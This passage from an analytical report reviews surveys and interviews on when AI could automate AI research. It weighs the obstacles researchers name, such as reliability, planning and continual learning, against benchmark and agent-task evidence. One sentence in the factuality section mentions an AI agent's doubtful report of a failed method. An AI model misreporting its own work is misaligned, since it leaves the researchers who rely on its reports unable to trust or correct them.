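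Other news reports were unclear about whose views they were describing. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* refers to a panel of hundreds of researchers, which treats the 24 authors and the 475 survey respondents as one group. Fortune says that a majority of academics appears to back LeCun, but about a third of the respondents gave a main affiliation outside academia.

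### What panel members have said since

Several contributors to the report have explained their doubts to journalists. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Live Science that the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Russell blames the design of current models, arguing that they need enormous circuits and vast amounts of data to represent concepts even roughly. This is the start of an argument that model design is a bottleneck. Live Science added that some respondents saw OpenAI's failure to release GPT-5 by then as a sign of trouble. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so that evidence no longer holds, but Russell's argument about circuits doesn't depend on it.

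Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, told Brodsky something similar in *Beyond big models*, an article published by Rossi's employer, IBM. Rossi thinks models must "truly understand, not just predict", and suggests that a symbolic component could check whether a language model's answer makes logical sense. IBM is working on such hybrids, so Rossi has both expertise and a stake in them. Rossi also warned that people mean different things by AGI, which is a good reason to be careful with any percentage about it.

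In December 2025, AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presented a video discussion of AGI between Russell, Holger Hoos and Eric Horvitz, moderated by Rossi. The video may be a recording of a live AAAI webinar on AGI that UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) announced for 16 June 2025 with the same four people. The recording date is worth checking before citing the video as the panel's view at the end of 2025.

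Russell and Rossi gave no dates in their remarks to Live Science and IBM. Thomas Dietterich, another panel member, told Live Science that big technological advances have in the past needed 10 to 20 years "to show big returns". He was drawing on the history of other technologies to discuss when generative AI will pay off for the companies that invest in it, not what AI will be able to do.

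## What researchers say when asked to explain their forecasts

A few research teams have asked AI researchers for the reasons behind their expectations, sometimes along with a date. The AI researchers mostly named obstacles. Those who expect automation soon named much the same obstacles as those who expect it late, but the two groups disagreed about how long the obstacles will last.

### Who was asked, and how

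*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the interviews closest to the subject. The researchers spoke with 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, and five came from other firms and nonprofits.

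Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI, and eight through conference workshops. They found the other ten through professional contacts and by asking participants to recommend people who might disagree with them. Most of the 25 had therefore already thought about the subject, and their reasons are probably better developed than those of a typical respondent to the 2023 Expert Survey.

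The interviewer asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether the path there was clear, and what the constraints were, but none of the fourteen core questions asked for a date. The definition of automation was loose and covered any system "able to meaningfully contribute" to building leading models. Someone who thought such a system could be built without obstacles might still doubt that a researcher's whole job could be automated.

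Owen interviewed eight people for Epoch AI, each for an hour, after finding them through publications, contacts and referrals. Three worked at large industry labs or had recently left one, two worked on open-source models, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Owen asked what made their work hard to automate and what they expected over the next five years, so no one had to justify a forecast as distant as 2060.

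The Forecasting Research Institute gathers reasons on a far larger scale through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer five or six forecasting questions a month and write a "rationale" for each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The Institute invited highly cited computer scientists, people who had written top-rated conference papers, contributors to leading models and staff of well-funded AI companies, among others. More than half of the computer scientists are professors. The experts' rationales average 92 words. The first three surveys asked about general AI progress and its effects, but not about when AI could do an AI researcher's job.

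Two other sets of interviews are less useful for explaining the dates researchers forecast. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson interviewed five researchers about a hypothetical future in which AI research is already fully automated. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, 92 of them selected at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Those conversations were mainly about the risk from advanced AI, as Gates explains in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*.

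The teams also differed in how they turned answers into findings. Owen read through the interviews several times, looking for repeated themes and counting who raised each one. For the 2025 interviews, Severin Field alone devised the categories after reading the transcripts, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have reached the same counts. For the charts that sort participants by overall position, the team had Anthropic's model Claude classify the transcripts one at a time. The counts are slightly inconsistent. In one passage, all but one participant accept that AI might improve itself, while in another, two dismiss the idea. Murphy and colleagues quote many rationales but don't count them, using phrases such as "a common sentiment" instead.

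### A tally of the reasons

The table shows how many people gave each reason. "Quoted" means the team reports the reason without a count, and a dash means the team doesn't report it as a theme.

| Kind of reason | Reason | Owen (8 people) | Field and colleagues (25 people) | Murphy and colleagues (339 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named obstacle | AI's work is unreliable | 4 | – | quoted |
| Named obstacle | open-ended planning | 4 | – | – |
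| Named obstacle | making use of very long inputs | 3 | – | – |
| Named obstacle | deep reasoning | 2 | – | – |
| Named obstacle | new ideas, or judging them | 2 | up to 15 | – |
| Named obstacle | computing power or energy | 3 | 11 | quoted |
| Named obstacle | training data | – | 5 | quoted |
| Named obstacle | researchers need to know their own code | 2 | – | – |
| Named obstacle | a conceptual breakthrough is needed | – | quoted | quoted |
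| Past forecasts | earlier promises about AI failed | – | quoted | quoted |
| Definition | dislike of the term "intelligence explosion" | – | 2 | – |
| No reason given | | not counted | not counted | not counted |

The counts come from the research teams, but the grouping into four kinds is this report's, and some of the placements are debatable. For example, the worry that researchers need to know their own code is about whether automation would help them, not whether AI could write the code. The "up to 15" is the least precise count. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate, but Field and colleagues don't say how many expected this.

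Owen asked interviewees what makes automation difficult, and Field and colleagues asked where the constraints lie. Both questions prompt people to name obstacles, so the table doesn't show that named obstacles are the usual basis for late dates. LEAP's rationales are better evidence on this point because panelists can justify a forecast however they like. Panelists appeal to past forecasts as well as obstacles, but without a count, nobody can say which is more common.

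### The same obstacles with different dates

Owen concludes that researchers disagree greatly about when the hard problems will be solved, but mostly agree on what they are. All eight interviewees thought coding and debugging would be easier to automate than forming hypotheses or interpreting results. But two expected AI to take over many research tasks completely within five years, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help with routine work.

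Owen's interviewees raised the first five obstacles in the table 15 times in all, and in five of those cases the person expected substantial improvement within five years. Two of the five were about reliability, two about open-ended planning and one about long inputs. Nobody predicted substantial improvement in deep reasoning or novelty within that time. Some of those who didn't predict it may have been unsure rather than expecting no improvement, and most of the eight interviewees stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions. An obstacle that lasts five years from 2024 would also delay automation only until 2029.

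The two pessimists may have expected AI to progress as quickly as the other interviewees did. Owen described two tasks to each interviewee: replacing the attention mechanism in a model's code and measuring the result, and fixing a bug in code that runs on graphics chips. Most thought that an AI agent able to do such work would speed up their research substantially, and one estimated that automating the first kind of task would save 60% of working time. The two pessimists doubted that it would help so much. One interviewee argued that writing the code yourself, and seeing every decision it involves, is "part of what's necessary in order to do good research". An AI system could therefore complete both tasks without changing the minds of people who hold this view.

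In the 2025 interviews, too, both optimists and sceptics distinguished ideas from execution. Two participants thought validation was the hard part, because AI can easily produce many ideas but someone has to pick out the good ones. A PhD student, who made the argument in most detail, said that most research ideas are mediocre, a few matter a great deal, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. The student argued that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, so they are poorly suited to recognising the exceptional ones.

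This is a proper bottleneck argument, but it did not lead the student to forecast a late date. They expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of pre-training models, the first and largest stage of training, within "the next one or two years". The bottleneck applied to ideas that change the whole field, and the student evidently thought that a lot of valuable research does not require such ideas.

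Eleven participants mentioned computing power. Some saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others saw physical limits. Those who saw limits often gave them as a reason to doubt that progress would become explosive once AI was doing the research, but someone with that doubt could still expect AI to do the research quite soon.

LEAP's panelists were explaining forecasts about AI in general, but they named similar obstacles. One who expected slow progress wrote that energy would be "the chief bottleneck". Others thought that even moderate progress by 2030 would require "a massive paradigm shift", and did not expect one soon. Some who expected AI to spread slowly through science cited its unreliability, and one called it "a black box that hallucinates". Panelists who expected fast progress often extrapolated trends such as the growing length of the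 tasks that AI can complete.

### Appeals to the past, on both sides

Some of LEAP's panelists gave reasons like Keller's, without identifying anything that AI lacks. One called a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would soon write 90% of code in the United States "a fantastic dud". Another recalled that Elon Musk had long promised self-driving cars and that the results had always been worse than promised. A third wrote that radical change in major systems "just takes longer than 4-5 years".

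Academics also told Field and colleagues that their profession was sceptical after decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. They were describing the culture around them, which may not be why any one of them doubted an early date. But a young researcher may learn from that culture that confident AI forecasts are embarrassing, without ever having looked up how earlier ones turned out.

Past forecasts can also be a reason to expect automation soon. A researcher who used to work at a leading AI company said that people inside these companies remember the objections of two and four years ago, which "just turned out to be false". This researcher was judging by past predictions that AI would get stuck, whereas the academics were thinking of past predictions that it would succeed.

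Two LEAP panelists drew different conclusions from the same few years. One thought progress since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years. The other called the progress of the last three years "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow.

### Unclear definitions and missing reasons

The tally includes almost no doubts about definitions. Two participants in the 2025 interviews disliked the term "intelligence explosion", but that is hardly a reason to forecast a late date. Such doubts may have come up rarely because the interviewer defined each term when it first arose and LEAP gives panelists detailed criteria for its questions.

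Inconsistent definitions still make the results hard to interpret. In spring 2026 LEAP's median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happened at all. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI in its main text as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. A footnote refers instead to beating the best human performance. Someone could have good reason to doubt that AI will soon beat the best humans but no reason to doubt that it will soon meet the main text's lower standard. Panelists also said what would enable or block AGI by 2040, and their answers would be the best starting point for a proper count of reasons.

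A similar problem affected the question behind many of the rationales quoted above. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030. Murphy and colleagues first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance that it would happen. After critics objected, the Institute changed the description to the percentage of panelists expected to choose that scenario. A panelist could therefore have given a low figure for rapid progress because they thought other panelists would be hard to impress, although the published rationales are mostly about AI itself. The critics also pointed out that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could load dishwashers, so panelists who expected slow progress may still have expected substantial advances.

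Nobody counted the people who had no reason for their forecasts. One panelist's entire published comment was "Rapid progress scenario is unhinged", which states a strong opinion without supporting it. But such people are hard to identify through interviews and written comments, because interviewers ask follow-up questions when they hear an unsupported opinion, and panelists usually write something when given an empty comment box.

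### Academics and company researchers

In the 2025 interviews, most researchers at leading companies thought steady improvements offered a fairly clear path to automating AI research. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to remove. But one professor, asked about automating the work of a PhD student, said "I don't see any obstacle", and one company researcher thought data might limit how far self-improvement could go.

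Academic and company researchers mostly seem to have weighed the same obstacles differently. Both brought up the difference between ideas and execution, but company researchers tended to think that ordinary progress would deal with it. Field and colleagues do not break down the counts for computing power or data by employer, so a more exact comparison isn't possible. The clearest difference in kind was that academics pointed to AI's history of broken promises, while company researchers pointed to past objections that had failed.

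The groups are also very small. In a made-up example, six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics call the path clear. If employer made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the companies' favour about one time in eight.

LEAP's much larger panel shows no such divide in its forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so most of the industry group came from outside the companies where Field and colleagues found the most confidence. Employees of the top AI labs were also much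 less likely to join. They made up 18% of the people invited and 8% of those who answered the first survey. Murphy and colleagues gave the lab employees' answers extra weight to compensate, but weighting can't recover the views of people who didn't take part. LEAP's white paper groups the rationales by how high the forecast was, not by employer, so it doesn't show whether the groups reached similar numbers for different reasons.

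Academic and company researchers may differ more in what they feel free to say than in what they believe. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that their leaders encourage discussion of AI that improves AI. One PhD student said that anyone who raises it in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and the professor who saw no obstacle described scepticism as "a cultural thing in academia". An academic who fears such derision has some incentive to mention an obstacle even when privately expecting automation soon. Sceptical participants pointed out that company researchers have the opposite incentive, because their employers need to impress investors. Field and colleagues kept participants anonymous, which should have reduced both pressures.

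### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An interviewer can influence the answers. Field and colleagues asked participants what they thought of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development that year, and summarised it for anyone who hadn't read it. They then asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion and whether they were "skeptical of parts", which more or less invites an objection. Gates presented arguments for worrying about advanced AI and then discussed them with interviewees. Five or six months later, 51% of the interviewees reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. If an hour of conversation can change beliefs, people may also think of some of their reasons during the interview.

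The greater danger with written rationales is that people choose a number first and find an argument for it afterwards. LEAP pays its experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, with prizes for accurate forecasts and for the best rationales. The money probably makes people take more care, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. But a prize for rationales can reward a well-argued paragraph about energy supplies even if the expert chose 2050 only because it felt about right.

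In a late 2025 survey on AI research and development, LEAP panelists who agreed on the direction of AI's effects often disagreed deeply about the causes, which suggests that a forecast alone reveals little about the reasons for it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centers to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without many more employees.

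A better test is to ask people what would change their minds and then see whether it does. Field and colleagues asked this question, and 22 of the 25 transcripts include discussion of milestones or evidence. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas in areas they had not been trained on. If models do improve in this way and the researcher's forecast doesn't change, the forecast probably wasn't based on models lacking that ability.

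LEAP can track how the same people's forecasts change over time. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, by solving five of fifteen problems. By spring 2026, experts who had also answered the first survey had raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is a technology as important as electricity. The programming result came about five years early but was followed by only this small change, which suggests that few of them had based their forecasts of AI's impact on its weakness at programming.

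## The argument that current methods lack abilities research needs

Many of the obstacles that researchers name in interviews are abilities that AI supposedly lacks, such as open-ended planning. Academics make the case more fully in AAAI's March 2025 report, in which senior researchers list, topic by topic, what current systems cannot do. The argument that a missing ability is a bottleneck has the usual three premises: AI research needs the ability, systems built with current methods lack it, and neither those methods nor their likely successors will supply it soon.

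The panel's members defend the second premise in detail. They were writing about AI in general, so they did not address which abilities AI research needs, and they say little about timing. The first premise also holds only if the ability has no adequate substitute. Accountants needed to be quick at mental arithmetic until calculators gave them another way to get the sums right.

### Reasoning with guaranteed correctness

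Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati, who chaired the chapter on reasoning, contrast formal reasoning with reasoning that is merely plausible. Formal reasoning guarantees a true conclusion if the starting information is true. One example is a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values meets every logical condition in a list. Each step follows a rule that cannot derive a false statement from true ones, so if the solver finds that no combination works, none does.

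A language model produces the steps of an argument from patterns it learned in text. Most steps may be right, but the process can also produce a wrong step that resembles a right one. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a fifty-step argument has only about a 60% chance of being right throughout.

Very little AI research needs a guarantee of this kind. Nobody can prove in advance that a large model with sparse attention will train well, so researchers train one to find out. The chapter's chairs themselves cite the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought science combined deduction with induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (guessing at an explanation), and of these only deduction comes with a guarantee. The chairs also point out that people find guaranteed reasoning hard. That is a good reason to build solvers, but if human researchers do their jobs without this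 ability, the jobs can't require it.

Some theoretical work needs proofs, which a model can write and test with a proof checker, a program that accepts only valid steps. Passing this test doesn't show that the theorem was worth proving, or that its formal statement means what the researcher intended.

Bessiere, Hoos and Kambhampati want guarantees most of all for AI agents that work on their own, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A company might well keep people in charge of its automated research for that reason, which would delay adoption but would not affect whether AI could do the work.

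### Learning, remembering and planning

Panel members also think current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack a structured episodic memory, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Episodic memory is memory for particular events, such as what went wrong in last Tuesday's experiment.

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed, and the model can use new information only if it appears in the text the model is currently working from. When the session ends, that information is lost unless the surrounding software has saved it.

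Learning during a project matters much more to research than guaranteed correctness does. Written notes may make up for an AI agent's forgetting past experiments, but they are a poorer substitute for the skill a person gains during a project. A doctoral student who has watched two hundred training runs fail may get good at spotting the next failure without being able to explain how. An agent can read notes on all two hundred runs, but the notes contain only what somebody could put into words. An AI company could instead train its next model on the records of those runs. That model would learn the lessons in batches, months late, which is inconvenient during a project but may be good enough between projects.

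People outside universities recognise the same gap. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* lists continual learning among the abilities Hassabis considers missing, along with hierarchical planning, which means breaking an action into smaller ones. *Continual Learning* treats the gap in long-term memory as a reason nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. If so, the gap is a reason to give a very wide range of dates, but not to favour the late end.

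Planning has changed more since the panel wrote. In late 2024 Virginia Dignum and Michael Wooldridge, who chaired AAAI's chapter on agents, thought that researchers had not fully achieved their thirty-year-old aim of building robust autonomous systems capable of long-term reasoning. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* cites a study of software engineering and related research tasks, which found that the length of tasks the best systems could complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours during 2025. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports that agents' scores on MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, rose from 17% in 2024 to roughly 65% in early 2026.

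An agent that finishes a two-hour engineering task must be able to plan over two hours. But neither result shows that an agent can run a project for months, or that it gets better at research by doing research. To test directly whether it improves, researchers could give an agent ten related projects in a row and measure whether it needed fewer failed experiments for the tenth than for the first. They would also have to give the tenth project to a fresh copy of the agent with no notes, to check that the project wasn't just easier.

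### Does a language-model researcher need a body?

Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on embodied AI, argues that a system cannot learn how to act by passively taking in text or video. Passive systems typically learn which things occur together, while a system that acts can also learn what causes what by changing one thing and seeing what happens.

Suppose that models trained with a certain trick tend to get high scores in published papers. The trick may help, or perhaps the well-funded laboratories that favor it also have better data. Researchers can find out by training two models that differ only in the trick, but not by reading more papers from the same laboratories.

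AI research needs this sort of causal knowledge, since most experiments in the field test the effect of some change. That doesn't mean the researcher needs a physical body. An agent with access to code and computers can edit a line, start a training run, look at the result and revise its explanation, so it can intervene in what it is studying. Mackworth accepts that embodiment is "not strictly necessary" for learning causal models, and only a fifth of those who answered AAAI's questions on the topic considered robotics essential even to research on embodied AI.

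Mackworth also asks whether agents trained in simulation are "doomed to succeed". A robot that does well in a simulated kitchen may fail in a real one, where the drawers stick. This worry mostly disappears when the work itself is software. A training run on a computer is the actual experiment, so an agent that learns from training runs has no gap between simulation and reality to cross. (It may have a gap between small runs and large ones, but human researchers have that problem too.)

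Physical knowledge matters for parts of AI research. Robotics research needs trials with robots, and Mackworth notes that writers leave out much of the everyday knowledge they assume their readers share. A system without that knowledge might design a silly test for a household assistant. The lack of a body is therefore a fair reason to expect robotics research to be automated late, but a weak reason to expect the same of research on language models. Respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey gave one date for "AI researcher", so those who pictured a robotics laboratory could reasonably have given a later date than those who pictured a person at a keyboard.

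### Getting the facts right

Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factuality and trustworthiness, connects false statements with the way language models remember. They rebuild a memory from bits of information distributed across the network rather than retrieving it from a fixed store, so roughly the same process can produce a real reference or an invented one. In December 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly answered fewer than half of SimpleQA's short, deliberately difficult factual questions. Kautz considered the problem "far from solved".

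Researchers need accurate facts, but they rarely need to memorize them because they can look them up. Kautz describes similar remedies for AI, such as retrieving relevant documents before answering or checking claims with calculators and citation databases. These remedies depend on good sources, and a system that searches the whole web may pick up errors and even satire.

False statements about the agent's own work, like the doubtful report of a failed method that Owen's interviewee described, endanger research more than faulty recall does. The correct answer is usually in the code and the records of the run, not in any library, so a second program or a person can often find the error, but only by redoing some of the work. Research therefore needs the whole process, including the checks, to be factually reliable more than it needs any one model to have an accurate memory.

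### Humanity's First Exam

By late 2026 it was hard to argue that models lacked the ability to reason. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes rapid gains during 2025 in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics. It also reports that companies competed more on cost, reliability and usefulness as the best models became harder to tell apart. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested reliability directly. It contrasts AI's part in formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem with its errors on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture.

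The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups. The four questions in a group test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Kelly and colleagues put every question to 18 models six times, without tools, and estimated how often a model would get a whole group right four times over, which takes sixteen correct answers. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct is

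C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways of choosing four things from n. A perfect record gives 15/15. One mistake gives 5/15, or a third. The group's score is the product of the scores for its four questions, so a model that gets 23 of the 24 answers right still scores only a third for the group.

| Model | One try | All sixteen | Mathematical and algorithmic, all sixteen | Reasoning and language, all sixteen | Vision, all sixteen |
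|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |

These five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% when they had to be right all sixteen times. The figures for reasoning and language are the least certain because they come from only 18 groups.

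A model that lacked a skill altogether should fail all four questions in a group, but this was unusual. When one of the top twelve models made any mistakes in a group, it usually (in 61% to 85% of cases, depending on the model) made them on just one question and answered the other three correctly every time. So the models mostly had the skills but did not apply them consistently.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a set of slightly older models had got wrong, so the 86% doesn't describe easy questions in general. The people they tested answered one question from each group with pen and paper and were right 91% of the time, even though the team had already thrown out questions that two or more of the four people missed. Nobody asked the same person the same question four times, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

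For research, the kinds of mistakes matter more than the total. About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Such errors would trouble a researcher who had to read results off a chart, but an agent can usually get the underlying numbers. Another 8% came from answering the familiar version of a question, such as giving the textbook solution to a riddle after the examiners had changed its key condition. These errors were rare, but they are worrying in research, where interesting results often depart from the textbook. They also fit the complaint in Brodsky's article on Francesca Rossi's views that models lack a conceptual model of reality and so struggle with unfamiliar problems.

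Reliability is rising quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% on the sixteen-answer measure, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74%. More reasoning before each answer also helps. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Research on language models consists largely of text and symbols, so it should benefit more from extra reasoning than most work does.

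### When a high average is not enough

The sceptics' best reply is that a system with a high average success rate can still be unfit to work alone. Research projects involve hundreds of decisions, and an unnoticed mistake in the first week can spoil everything that follows. If a project has 500 decisions that matter and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If checks catch nine in ten mistakes, the chance of finishing without an uncaught mistake rises to about 61%.

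Much therefore depends on the checks, and Kelly and colleagues provide some good evidence for the sceptics' view. Different models often fail the same question. In one group of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one but had little trouble with the other three. A second model that checks the first may therefore repeat its mistake. Running the same model again catches only the errors it makes some of the time, which accounted for roughly half of the shortfall. The other half came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

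People and models, however, tend to fail on different types of question. Those that people found hardest, such as logical deduction, were often the easiest for models, and the reverse held for counting objects and reading text in images. This makes a person an unusually good checker of a model's work. Full automation would remove that person, which is a problem for the view that it will come soon. It is uncertain how far this result applies to research, because the exam's questions are elementary and more than half of them include pictures.

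A rough calculation shows how much this reply should move the date. Take an agent that completes two-hour tasks half the time, as the best ones did during 2025 according to Transformer, and assume that it runs the same risk of failure in every hour of work. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then

P(t) = 0.5^(t/2)

An agent rated at "two hours" must stick to tasks of about 18 minutes to succeed 90% of the time, and to tasks of under two minutes to succeed 99% of the time. The sceptics are right that the rating makes such an agent sound far more dependable than it is.

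But on the same assumption, the task length at 99% reliability grows as fast as the length at 50%. The 50% length is always about 69 times as long, and growing 69-fold takes about six doublings. Anthropic's figures for Claude imply a doubling about every four months. If that continued, 99% reliability would come about two years after 50% reliability on tasks of the same length. That is a serious delay for a company with a 2028 target, but it is far too short to explain a date like 2060.

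The assumption of a steady risk may overestimate the agent. Models failed some questions all six times, which suggests that some failures come from specific problems the agent cannot solve however often it tries. A long project is more likely than a short task to contain such a problem. If so, more attempts and more checking by similar models would not help much, and the date would depend on whether new training enables agents to solve these problems.

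### Scaling, or the new methods that sceptics asked for?

This brings in the third premise. Much of AI's recent progress has come with reinforcement learning, tool use and teams of agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This resembles scaling in some ways, since the basic idea is decades old and companies can get more out of it by using more computing power. But learning from the results of its own attempts is different from learning to continue existing text.

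The AAAI chapters are a fairer standard than any definition of scaling, because they were written before most of this progress and record what the sceptics thought was missing. Mackworth wanted systems that learn by acting, which a model does in software when it writes code, runs it and learns from the outcome. Kautz recommended giving models tools to check facts. Dignum and Wooldridge suggested that treating language models as members of a multi-agent system could be a sustainable way to combine different approaches, but warned that turning them into agents could add needless complexity and heavy computing costs. Companies have done much of what the panel's members suggested on these points. They have not clearly supplied learning that continues after release, because reinforcement learning ordinarily ends before then and the weights are fixed again.

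Academics have since described the shift themselves. AI100 is a Stanford study in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. In its November 2026 report, the panel found, among other things, that scaling is running short of data and computing power, and that the frontier has moved towards reasoning and the computing power a model uses while answering (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Wooldridge chaired the panel, and its members included Peter Norvig, who had contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI.

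The panel did not infer that progress would be slow. According to Smith, its members think that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

Recent progress therefore weakens the third premise, whether sceptics attribute that progress to scaling or to new methods. If it came from scaling, then scaling has produced much of the planning and reasoning that sceptics expected it not to. If it came from new methods, useful ones arrived within a couple of years of the complaint, so needing another is a weak reason to expect a long wait. The abilities still missing may be harder to achieve than those gained so far, but sceptics have to argue that for each ability.

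AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* divides advances into routine research, "standard breakthroughs" like the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024, and "paradigm shifts" on the scale of the transformer. Routine research seems enough to make models consistent on simple questions, at least outside vision, because their consistency improves from version to version. Learning on the job could require a standard breakthrough or a paradigm shift, and nobody can be confident which. The lack of this ability supports a late date for automating AI research only if the ability requires a paradigm shift and there is reason to expect that shift to take decades.

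The AAAI chapters do not give that reason. Bessiere, Hoos and Kambhampati leave open whether human-level reasoning requires breakthroughs beyond both language models and traditional symbolic methods. Mackworth sees "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level embodied agents, and thinks researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks. The chapter on factuality does predict a delay, but it is as vague about the length as the survey answers on factuality were.

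Sceptics have a better argument for the third premise, based on reinforcement learning's need for a score on each attempt. A program can score a small coding problem in minutes, so a model can practise on a huge number of them. It may take a year to find out whether a research direction works, and even then experts may disagree about whether it was worth the time. With so few scores, and such unreliable ones, a model could become excellent at running experiments while learning little about which to choose. Companies might get around this by scoring models on how well they predict the results of experiments that people have already run, which also takes minutes. But a model trained that way would learn from experiments that human researchers thought worth running, and it might be worse at recognising a promising one that they had all passed over.

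## The argument that doing research tasks is not doing a researcher's job

Choosing a research direction is hard to practise because years may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. Some academics accept that AI may soon do most research tasks, but expect people to keep doing work of this kind, such as choosing which questions to pursue and noticing when a result is wrong. If they are right, the number of tasks AI can complete is a poor guide to when it could do the whole job.

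### Narayanan's premises

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University whose team studies how to evaluate AI agents, states the argument most clearly in a note about Anthropic's chart of how much of its research Claude leads. He thinks it skips several steps to infer from AI's growing part in research at leading companies that full automation is on the way. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) observes that some people make this inference. Narayanan's objection is that researchers can delegate a task that AI has not fully automated, AI can automate every task without automating the process that connects them, and a more automated process may not bring faster progress.

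His argument has three premises:

1. AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task.
2. Research also includes "interstitial tasks", which fall between the specified ones and are essential but hard to formalize.
3. Research as a whole can go no faster than people do this remaining work.

Narayanan concludes that even if AI did every specified task, people would still be a bottleneck and progress would not suddenly jump. The third premise, that the slowest component sets the pace, also underlies *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology article about a study by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan and others.

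Narayanan supports this conclusion with the example of software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. By default, Narayanan expects the same of AI research. The precedent is useful, but it is a single case covering about a year, and companies often take longer than that to reorganize around a new tool.

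Narayanan also expects AI to make researchers' ideas more alike, because they all consult similar models. That could slow the field even while each researcher gets more done. This is a reason to doubt that automation would speed up progress, but it gives no reason to think AI can't do a researcher's job.

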